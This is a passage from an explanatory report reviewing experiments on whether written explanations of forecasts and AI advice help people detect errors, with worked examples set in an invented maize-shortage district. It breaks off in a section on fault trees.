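Students who received explanations changed a smaller share of the point forecasts, by 20 to 25 percentage points, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the students without explanations. In a companion experiment, the researchers told some students that an expert had adjusted the forecasts but gave no reasons. Those students changed 72% of point forecasts, compared with 73% among students who thought the forecasts came straight from the software. Since mentioning an expert made almost no difference, the written reasons probably account for most of the reduction in changes.

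The expert gave reasons for adjustments that left the forecasts slightly less accurate than the original statistical ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Each series was a base value plus a steady trend and random noise, so any other pattern the expert saw was an illusion. Students who read the expert's reasons were more willing to accept the adjusted forecasts.

Explanations did improve the intervals. Students without them narrowed 52% of the intervals they received, and students with them narrowed 36%. A narrower interval is more likely to miss the true value, so here it helped that explanations discouraged changes. (Önkal and colleagues write in one place that the groups' intervals did equally well, but their own test found a significant difference.)

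An earlier experiment, which Lawrence, Davies and colleagues presented at a forecasting conference in 2001 as *Improving forecast utilization by providing explanations*, compared two kinds of explanation. Technical explanations, a type of trace, described the forecasting method and the reasons for choosing it. Managerial explanations, a type of justification, described what the forecast meant for the series in question. According to a summary by Gönül and colleagues, both kinds increased acceptance and made people more confident. The summary doesn't mention any test of whether participants noticed bad forecasts.

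Feddersen reviews two experiments that came closer to testing error detection, using rumours instead of explanations. Remus and colleagues (1998) gave business students correct rumours, incorrect rumours or none about where a series was heading. The students used the correct rumours well and quickly identified the incorrect ones. But participants in an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues (2011) kept acting on rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time. People may find it harder to dismiss a source that is often right, and a useful forecasting system should be right more often than those rumours were.

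### Showing the parts of a forecast, or why it failed

Feddersen also ran an experiment that used a graphical breakdown of each forecast instead of written reasons. In one example, the system predicted sales of 70 units of a food product on Memorial Day, a US holiday. The breakdown started from a general sales level of 72, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, then added 43.1 for the holiday. The breakdown is faithful because the forecasting program, Prophet, calculates each forecast by adding these parts.

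The 230 participants were online workers who either had management or sales jobs or were students aiming for them. Each reviewed two-week forecasts for three Walmart products on one of three versions of the screen. In the table, an error of 1.00 means that participants' final forecasts were exactly as accurate as the ones they received.

| Screen | Forecasts changed | Relative error of final forecasts | Satisfaction |
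|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Forecast with breakdown | 78% | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Breakdown with adjustable parts | 62% | 1.08 | 4.31 |

Participants who saw the forecast broken down into parts changed fewer forecasts and made smaller changes overall, but they weren't significantly more accurate. On average, all three groups made the forecasts worse. The results varied most when people could adjust the parts of the forecast, because redrawing a trend line or dragging one weekday up or down could cause a large error.

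People were most satisfied, and rated their own understanding of the model highest, when they saw only the forecast, with no explanation of the model. Feddersen suggests that the more complex screens made people realise how much they didn't understand. If so, a planner who feels less sure after reading an explanation may have learned something from it, and a buyer who relies on satisfaction surveys would choose the wrong system.

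The setting may have exaggerated the tinkering, because participants earned a bonus for improving a forecast and lost nothing for making it worse. Experienced online workers may also have picked the simplest version of the task, which paid best for the time it took.

The original plan included a test of error detection. In one forecast, recent Monday sales had risen by 30% and Tuesday sales had fallen by 20%, but the model had not been updated. Another forecast came with bad advice from an imaginary colleague. Some pilot participants felt overwhelmed, so Feddersen removed both forecasts before the main experiment, which measured acceptance, accuracy and satisfaction.

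Prophet's forecast for one product happened to be visibly too low, and participants improved it considerably. Across the products, they improved the forecasts on average only where Prophet had done worse than a simpler statistical method. People can apparently spot some bad forecasts by looking at a graph, but this doesn't show that the breakdown helped them do it.

Explanations can also focus on a forecast that has already failed. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020), in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, studied a model that predicted sales at the shops of Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer. About 4% of its predictions had unusually large errors. For each of these, a table listed the five inputs that had influenced the prediction most and the range of values for each input that would have led to a reasonable prediction. For example, one shop had 226 staff, when that range was 95 to 153.

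The researchers showed these tables to 44 people from the company and the University of Amsterdam, and recruited another 31 who saw no explanations. People who saw the tables were more likely to agree that they understood why the model made large errors. But they did not trust the model significantly more, and they were no more willing to support its use. Explaining a failure doesn't seem to reassure people the way explaining a forecast does, although 75 people may be too few to reveal a small effect. The researchers also recruited the group without explanations later, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

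People with the tables then judged whether two further predictions would have large errors, and 84% were right each time. This is close to a test of error detection, but the tables made the answer fairly obvious by showing which inputs were out of range. People without the tables couldn't attempt the question, so the 84% has no baseline.

The ranges would be a poor way to detect large errors. All five inputs were out of range for 48% of the predictions with large errors, but also for 24% of the reasonable ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, about 40 would have large errors. A manager who queried every prediction with all five inputs out of range would catch 19 of the large errors, but would also query about 230 reasonable predictions. The manager also couldn't get these ranges in time, because Lucic and colleagues calculate them using the actual sales.

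### Why causal stories persuade

A causal story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension, and gave higher probabilities.

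This can't be right, because an invasion followed by a suspension is only one of the ways a suspension could happen. A cause and its effect together can never be more probable than the effect alone:

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. It probably happens because the invasion gives people a reason for the suspension, which makes the whole story easier to imagine. The relief official in the invented maize district could make the same mistake by finding "more than 100,000 people will be in crisis" unlikely but "a fuel shortage will double transport costs, and more than 100,000 people will be in crisis" plausible. Adding an uncertain step to a causal chain makes the whole chain less probable, because the probabilities multiply, but it can also make the chain more convincing.

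The official may be right to raise their estimate if the explanation tells them that the fuel shortage has already begun. Raising it is a problem when the added cause is itself only a prediction. Explanations often mix predictions with events that have already happened, so the official needs to know which sentences describe which.

Explaining or imagining how an outcome could come about has a similar effect. In the experiments Koehler reviewed in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), people who did this generally became more confident that the outcome would occur. Koehler proposes that they temporarily treat the outcome as true, which changes how they interpret the evidence and makes other possibilities harder to see. A planner who reads an explanation of why 120,000 people will be in crisis may do the same, although reading an explanation could have a weaker effect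 than thinking one up.

The order of the sentences in an explanation may matter too. Önkal and colleagues cite an experiment by Mulligan and Hastie (2005) in which arranging the sentences in story order directly affected people's financial judgements. Written causal chains usually follow that order already.

### When correct causal information leads to worse decisions

Even true causal information doesn't always help. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested it on everyday decisions rather than forecasts. In the first experiment, 1,718 online participants advised a new student on how to avoid gaining weight. They could recommend a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends or watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change. Some participants saw only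 the question, while others also received a short text or a diagram about the causes of weight gain.

The second experiment was about a man with type 2 diabetes who wanted to avoid insulin injections. The best answer combined a healthier meal with exercise. In the third experiment, new participants answered both questions and reported how confident they were.

| Correct answers | No causal information | Causal text | Causal diagram |
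|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, first experiment | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Weight, third experiment | 89.1% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| Diabetes, second experiment, people without the condition | 69.9% | not tested | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, third experiment, people without the condition | 66.9% | not tested | 86.6% |

Causal information made people worse at the weight question, a subject nearly everyone has some experience with. It made people without diabetes much better at the diabetes question. In the second experiment, people with type 2 diabetes did slightly worse with the diagram, but there were only 23, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

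The diagram changed people's confidence in the same direction as their accuracy. The share who were very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question, where accuracy fell, and rose from 41.7% to 68.8% on the diabetes question, where accuracy rose.

Zheng and colleagues think that people struggle to combine new causal information with what they already believe. Their fourth experiment suggested that this difficulty may come from feeling familiar with a subject, whether or not they know much about it. The weight diagram also led more people to recommend that Jane avoid her friends (4.4%, up from 0.9%), which may reflect a preference for acting on the first cause in a chain. A planner with the same preference might try to fix a distant cause when a later one would be easier to change.

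*Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in accuracy with 337 people and four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes. Participants answered 61.6% correctly with no causal information, 53.5% when it was given as text and 50.1% when it was given as a diagram. When asked to explain their choices, they mentioned many things the researchers hadn't provided, such as side effects, personal preferences and how hard it is to keep to a diet.

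People given a text did worse when it only partly matched their beliefs. Among people given diagrams, those who relied entirely on the information provided did better. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people made better choices when shown only the part of a causal model relevant to the decision, and worse choices when shown more.

Relief officials and stock managers usually know their subject well, so they may have the same difficulty with an explanation that partly contradicts their experience. But the participants in these studies were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and some of the "correct" answers are debatable. For example, the correct choice for a man at risk of diabetes was to take blood pressure medication, rather than to walk instead of driving twice a month. Experienced planners may also have better reasons than these participants did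 for disagreeing with an explanation. Both studies measured the accuracy of decisions using causal information that was meant to be true, so they couldn't test whether experience helps people notice a false link.

### What readers reward in an explanation

Forecasting tournaments provide a much larger test of whether readers can tell good reasoning from bad, because forecasters write down their reasons and the outcomes later become known. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 and covered world politics and economics. The median rationale was 35 words long.

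GPT-4o scored each rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, called Explanation Quality Markers. These include oversimplifying a complicated situation and using past events to estimate a probability. A statistical model then combined the scores into a single measure of quality. A forecast counted as accurate if it did better than the median of the 11 forecasts other people had made just before it.

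Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. None of the analytical patterns, including causal reasoning, was associated with lower accuracy. Causal reasoning is also too common for a reader to use it to pick out the forecasts to doubt.

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated how useful some rationales were without seeing the accompanying probabilities. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with accuracy for 5,190 rationales. They report correlations (r), which range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

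| | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the rationale | .62 | −.03 |
| Human ratings | – | .07 |
| Machine scores | .17 | .23 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that another accounts for. Length accounted for about 38% of the variation in the human ratings, but the ratings accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in accuracy. The machine scores accounted for about 5%. No measure could predict accuracy very well, because a sensible forecast can turn out wrong by chance.

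The raters were partly right about what makes a good rationale. They tended to prefer concrete facts, which were associated with more accurate forecasts, and dislike vague generalities, which were associated with less accurate ones. But they gave length far too much weight and almost ignored extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast when the researchers considered all the patterns together. They also often disagreed with one another.

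These raters knew the subject because they had forecast the same questions themselves. A planner has even less reason to treat length as a sign of quality when a language model writes the explanation, because the model can produce five paragraphs as easily as one. The machine scores also may not work well on such text, since Karvetski and colleagues developed them on rationales written by people.

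The machine scores were more useful for picking out weak rationales than for finding the best ones. The researchers sorted all 55,463 forecasts by score into nine equal groups. Average accuracy rose by 0.09 on their scale from the lowest group to the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. A planner could use a very low score as a reason to check a forecast, but a high score doesn't justify skipping the check. Even the low scores are only a rough guide, and the researchers did not test whether planners who used the scores caught more errors.

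Human readers did better in an independent dataset of 42,809 rationales about events in 2025, after GPT-4o's knowledge cut-off. For single forecasts, human ratings correlated with accuracy at .19, slightly higher than the machine scores at .16. Raters in this study judged how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts, whereas the tournament's raters had used a checklist of good forecasting habits. The different question may have helped, but the forecasters and topics also differed.

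Machine scoring did better at identifying good forecasters. In the newer dataset, each person's average human rating correlated at .33 with their accuracy, and their average machine score correlated at .46. A track record is a better guide than either for planners who can get one. In the original tournament, forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at about .70 with their accuracy in the next, compared with .55 for the machine scores of their rationales.

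## Whether explanations help people catch wrong AI advice

Most studies that directly test error detection use medical diagnosis, examination questions or the screening of proposals. These tasks already have agreed right answers, so researchers can count how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. The forecasting experiments in the previous section mostly measured acceptance and accuracy instead.

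Like planners, participants in these tests see an answer and some reasons without knowing whether the answer is right. If an explanation makes them more willing to accept wrong answers, a similar one will probably do the same to someone reading a forecast.

But some wrong forecasts are impossible to catch because they fail through events that nobody could have foreseen, whereas someone with enough skill could catch any wrong exam answer. Suppose 10 of the relief agency's 200 forecasts are wrong, six because of mistakes in the data or reasoning and four because unforeseeable floods closed the roads months later. Even a perfect reader would catch only the first six, so results from exams and diagnosis apply only to those.

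The AI was also wrong in 17% to 50% of cases in the experiments below, which is more often than a planner might expect from a good forecasting system. This may have made participants more suspicious than a planner would be.

### One-sided, two-sided and unedited reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared four kinds of explanation with no explanation. They recruited high-school graduates online, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them right and four wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

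There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw one of these:

- the reasoning trace, which is the full text R1 generated before its answer
- a summary of that trace, written by another model
- a one-sided explanation, in which a third model argued that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, in which the third model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

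The last two columns of the table apply the formulas for sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) to the published acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
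| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d', was at least as good with the reasoning trace as with the two-sided explanation. It was also better with the one-sided explanation or the summary than with no explanation. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really improved this ability.

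The trace and the two-sided explanation differ mainly in their effect on people's willingness to accept answers (the criterion). People who read the two-sided explanation were about as willing to accept answers as people who read no explanation, so their better judgement helped equally with right and wrong answers. They accepted 7.3 percentage points more of the right answers and 7.3 points fewer of the wrong ones. People who read the trace became more willing to accept answers in general. They accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers but caught no more of the wrong ones than people who read no explanation.

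Which is better depends on what the planner needs. Suppose planners at the relief agency accepted right and wrong forecasts at the rates in the table, with 10 wrong forecasts in 200. Without explanations, they would catch 4.6 errors on average and raise 75 false alarms. With the trace, they would still catch 4.6 but raise only 48 false alarms. With the two-sided explanation, they would catch 5.3 and raise 61. Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation would cost about 20 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. (Real planners would probably query fewer forecasts if they knew that errors were this rare.)

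These differences could easily be due to chance. Wrong answers accepted fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, or from 52 to 45 out of 96 in each group. (The percentages for these two groups fit 24 people each rather than 25.) If all the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.36 for each d' and about ±0.5 for a difference between two groups, which is more than the largest difference in the table, 0.42. The true margins are probably wider, because one person's eight answers are not independent of one another.

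In an appendix, Palod and colleagues test each of the other groups against the two-sided one, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems:

- Overall accuracy was higher with the two-sided explanation than with none (p = 0.032, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect). A simpler comparison put the gain at 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +17.0, so it could be zero.
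- People accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one (p = 0.017). Here too, the interval from a simpler comparison includes zero.
- The two-sided explanation did not significantly reduce the number of wrong answers accepted compared with no explanation (p = 0.156) or with the trace (p = 0.139).
- Accuracy was practically the same with the trace and the two-sided explanation (p = 0.933).

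The researchers did not test the trace against giving no explanation. Their statistical model also gives narrower margins of error than the raw counts would, although allowing for differences between people normally widens them. The two significant results therefore need to be repeated in a larger study. The experiment gives some reason to try two-sided explanations, but it doesn't establish that they work better than the alternatives.

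The participants' ratings suggest why a trace might be useful. After each judgement, participants reported whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said the one-sided explanation had helped 83% of the time and the trace 56.5% of the time, although the trace was the only one of these texts that R1 had generated while working towards its answer.

People accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers whose traces they rated helpful, and 11 of the 49 whose traces they rated unhelpful. They may have taken confused reasoning as a warning, and a second model removes that warning when it writes a tidy explanation. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have rated a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

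### When a good explanation supports a bad answer

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence about one-sided explanations. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescription problems each. Each problem described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of which was correct. Students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, saw GPT-4o's advice, which was right 73% of the time, and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons.

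The reasons raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, students gained 3.3 points overall:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3

The reasons also raised students' confidence when the advice was wrong, from 0.840 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 means complete certainty.

Khanna and colleagues think this happens because a language model writes from the patient details it is given, without access to the true answer. Its reasons are therefore as fluent for wrong advice as for right advice. People often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure, so listeners learn to treat fluent reasons as a sign that the speaker knows the answer. That habit fails with a language model, and it would fail in the same way for a planner reading a causal chain, because a model can explain a forecast of 120,000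 people in crisis as fluently as one of 60,000.

Half of the students saw advice as a single recommendation, and the other half saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Explanations of wrong advice did more harm with probabilities (−6.6 points) than with a single recommendation (−3.1 points), even though one might expect probabilities to make people more cautious. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the probabilities left students unsure and the explanation then resolved their doubt. This is discouraging for forecasts, which often come as probabilities, but these probabilities were one language model's estimates, not the output of a tested forecasting method.

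A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found a similar pattern among members of the public. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes how 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and an image-recognition model classified 10 of them correctly. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar photographs, or an explanation by a language model.

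The AI's answer alone raised people's accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. With the written explanation, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1 points. With the heat map or the similar photographs, both the gain and the loss were between these figures.

In one case, the image-recognition model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The language model had to explain that answer, so it matched the mole to the textbook signs of melanoma, pointing out that one half had a different shape from the other. The observation was accurate but misleading. An explanation of a wrong forecast can mislead in the same way, for example by citing genuine reports of high prices to support a prediction of a crisis that isn't coming.

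The table shows how much accuracy changed when researchers added a written explanation to the AI's answer. The last column is the share of answers the AI must get right for the explanation to raise accuracy overall. It equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

| | AI answers that were right | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
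| Khanna and colleagues, medical students | 73% | +6.3 points | −4.9 points | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues, public | 83% | +4.8 points | −6.5 points | 58% |
| Palod and colleagues, one-sided explanation | 50% | +13.6 points | −3.8 points | 22% |

In all three experiments, the AI was right more often than the break-even share, so average accuracy rose even though people caught fewer of its mistakes. (The average gain in the skin study was not statistically significant, and the figures from Palod and colleagues are uncertain for the reasons above.)

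In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the explanations led to about 4.6 more correct decisions per 100 when the advice was right and 1.3 fewer when it was wrong. They were therefore a net benefit only if following bad advice is less than about 3.5 times as harmful as rejecting good advice, which is unlikely for a relief official.

### Whether expertise protects people

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. The AI's answer alone raised the share who put the right disease first by 25.8 percentage points. With a written explanation added, the gain was 17.7 points, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong AI answers hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, with or without an explanation.

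Xu, quoted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says the difference is that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while people without training use the explanation to form their opinion.

But only 11.5% of the physicians' first diagnoses were correct without the AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who would have been wrong anyway and then copied a wrong answer from the AI would not have lowered the score. The results therefore don't prove that physicians noticed the AI's mistakes. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence, because the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The physicians' resistance weakened when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis.

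The written explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI. A planner who knows when to be unsure can ask for a second opinion, even if the explanation hasn't revealed the error.

Khanna and colleagues, however, found that explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students who were good at the task but appropriately unsure of themselves. The explanations raised these students' accuracy by only 3.6 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when it was wrong. Students who did poorly but felt certain gained the most. The exact figures are unreliable because they come from small subgroups of 257 students. Still, the capable students' doubts were often correct, so a persuasive text may do the most harm to people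 like them.

The two studies may be compatible, because a physician with years of practice can compare an explanation with many remembered cases, while a good student has knowledge but few cases to draw on. By that reasoning, a relief official who has worked through ten poor harvests in one district should be harder to mislead than a well-informed analyst who has just arrived, though neither study tested this directly.

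*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which experience did not protect the evaluators. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 early-stage innovations should advance in a competition. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendations, and some saw the same recommendations with written reasons.

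Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports results from a later version of the paper. The AI's recommendations improved evaluators' decisions only when given without reasons, even though evaluators followed them more often when reasons were included. The reasons had the strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection, and they led evaluators to reject more innovations that deserved to advance. Evaluators who saw reasons also made fewer "productive overrides", Lane and colleagues' term for cases where a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. The researchers think evaluators read the reasons instead of checking the proposal themselves.

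An innovation "deserved to advance" if an independent panel of experts thought it did. Nobody yet knew which innovations would succeed, so the experiment measured agreement with experts rather than with the outcome. A planner is in the same position when the only check on a forecast is a colleague's judgement. For a relief agency, the most similar mistake would be accepting a well-explained forecast that no crisis is coming.

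### The closest test to a forecast

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course, based on facts such as study time and absences, or whether a person earned more than a certain income. The outcomes were already on record, but participants couldn't look them up. GPT-4o gave a prediction for each case and was right roughly 70% of the time.

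One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations were post-hoc because the model gave its prediction first.

The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect. Extremely persuasive explanations made people slower to decide but did not increase reliance further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

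Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI more often when it was right, so they had some ability to spot its mistakes. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it matches what happened with the medical students.

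About 30% of the people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was 31% with neutral explanations and 23% to 24% with persuasive ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

Participants learned whether they were right after every decision, which should have helped them notice that good explanations sometimes accompany bad predictions. A relief official might wait six months for that feedback, and then struggle to interpret it because the agency's aid has changed the outcome. Explanations may therefore do more harm in real forecasting than they did in the study.

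### Results from many studies together

Researchers noticed this pattern before language models became common. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. Marusich and colleagues summarise it as finding that people given explanations based on rules or on the influence of each input often made no better decisions than with the AI's prediction alone.

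Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), and 0.2 is usually considered small. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to this gap. Most of the experiments used older systems, and pooling them can hide cases where explanations helped in some tasks and harmed in others.

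A review of medical imaging looks much more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* lists 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect of explanations on decision-making. Of these, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. Only six studies measured safety. Two of them reported an improvement, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

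These counts don't measure how large the improvements were, and they weight small and large studies equally. They also don't contradict the experiments above, in which average accuracy could rise while people caught fewer errors. A buyer who reads that explanations "improve decision-making" should ask for the results on cases where the AI was wrong.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

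*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a reason for these mixed results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. Describing the AI's reasoning clearly isn't enough, because a reader can follow every step and still not know whether the conclusion is right. They also argue that in most tasks the answer is hard to verify, whatever the explanation.

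Mazes are one of the exceptions where explanations help people catch wrong AI advice. Finding the way out of a large maze takes time, but someone who sees a proposed route can quickly check whether it goes through a wall. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five maze experiments with 731 people. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. They helped less when the maze was easy enough to solve without them, or when the explanation itself took effort to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more money by being right.

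Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People compare the effort of checking with the benefit of catching a mistake, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. If so, explanations fail to reduce overreliance in many experiments because they don't make checking easier.

A small study of AI-made plans fits this account. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked people to judge whether sequences of actions would achieve a goal in a simple artificial world with fixed rules. A language model's explanations made their judgements more accurate but had little effect on their trust. The result may not extend to a relief agency's plans, because a reader can check each action against the artificial world's rules, but there is no complete set of rules for distributing maize.

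Links to sources can also make checking easier. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which language models' explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in the explanations also reduced reliance on wrong answers. A planner who sees a contradiction has reason to doubt the advice without looking anything up.

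### Checking a causal chain

People can verify only part of a written causal chain. The table lists what the relief official could do in July about each of the four statements in the explanation for the invented maize district. The times are also invented.

| Statement | Available check | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall last season was 30% below average | Compare rain gauges with satellite estimates | One hour |
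| The harvest was therefore a quarter smaller | Read the harvest survey, then compare earlier dry years | One day |
| The price of maize will therefore rise by 40% before January | Ask traders about stocks and transport costs, and look at prices after earlier poor harvests | Three days |
| Poor households will then be unable to buy enough | Compare expected wages and food stocks with the predicted price | One week |

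The official can confirm the first two events because they have already happened. The last two are predictions, which nobody can confirm until January. The links that the forecast depends on most are harder to check than the facts. In the earlier calculation for this district, the link from harvest to price had the weakest evidence.

An official who checks only the easy statements may become too confident. Suppose each of the four statements has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is false is:

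1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

After the official confirms the first two, it is:

1 − 0.9² = 19%

Half of the explanation has passed, but it still has a nearly one in five chance of containing a mistake. The official may also feel that the whole forecast has been checked.

Even if all four statements are true, the number can still be wrong, because the same causal chain could lead to 60,000 people in crisis or to 120,000. A maze route, by contrast, must be correct if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Disproving a step is more informative than confirming one. If the official learns that traders have already brought in large stocks of maize, both the predicted price rise and the crisis become doubtful.

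Checking a causal explanation tests the system's forecast only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the calculation that produced the forecast. By Fok and Weld's standard, a faithful explanation can help planners find some errors but can't verify the forecast, while an unfaithful one is useful only as a separate argument about the world.

Fok and Weld also distinguish two ways of judging whether someone was right to rely on an AI. One is by the outcome, which makes following wrong advice a mistake. The other is by whether relying on the AI was a sensible strategy, given how accurate the AI and the person usually are. The second suits forecasts better when no one could have foreseen the error. An official who properly checks a forecast and accepts it, only for an unexpected flood to prove it wrong, has not been overreliant in any useful sense. A reviewer should separate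 such cases from those in which the official could have found the mistake in July.

### How an explanation changes the decision to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues' idea leads to a simple rule, which is that a planner should check a forecast when:

chance that the forecast is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

An explanation can make a forecast easier to check by pointing to a source or a specific step. It can also discourage checking by making the forecast seem less likely to be wrong.

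For example, a stock manager receives a forecast for spare parts. An error would cost $1,000, and a check takes $30 of staff time and always finds the error. Past records show that 5% of such forecasts are wrong, so checking prevents an average loss of 0.05 × $1,000 = $50. The manager checks because this is more than the $30 cost.

The supplier then adds a written explanation with a link to the sales data, which halves the cost of a check to $15. But the explanation is so convincing that the manager now thinks only 1% of the forecasts are wrong. A check appears to be worth just 0.01 × $1,000 = $10, so the manager stops checking. The manager now catches fewer errors, even though the forecasts are as unreliable as before and checking them costs less.

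If the manager instead kept using the recorded error rate of 5%, checking would still be worth $50 and would now cost only $15, so the explanation would save money without letting more errors through. The manager can do this only if someone records how often the forecasts are wrong and the manager trusts that record more than the impression left by a well-written explanation.

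## Finding missing links and unintended consequences

A planner who checks an explanation has to start from something in it. The relief official can investigate the rainfall because it is in the text, but nothing there would lead the official to consider the wages poor households will lose or the farmers who will be selling maize in April.

To notice a gap in an explanation, a planner has to recall knowledge from outside the text while reading it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes availability, the habit of judging an event likely if examples of it are easy to recall or imagine. The paper cites 1962 research on flood plains, in which managers seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from recent floods. An official who has never seen food aid discourage planting may likewise find that harm hard to imagine.

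### Hiding the branches of a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 paper, reports a test of whether people notice when branches are missing.

College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two groups saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Everyone was told that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

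Students who took the missing branches into account would have moved those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

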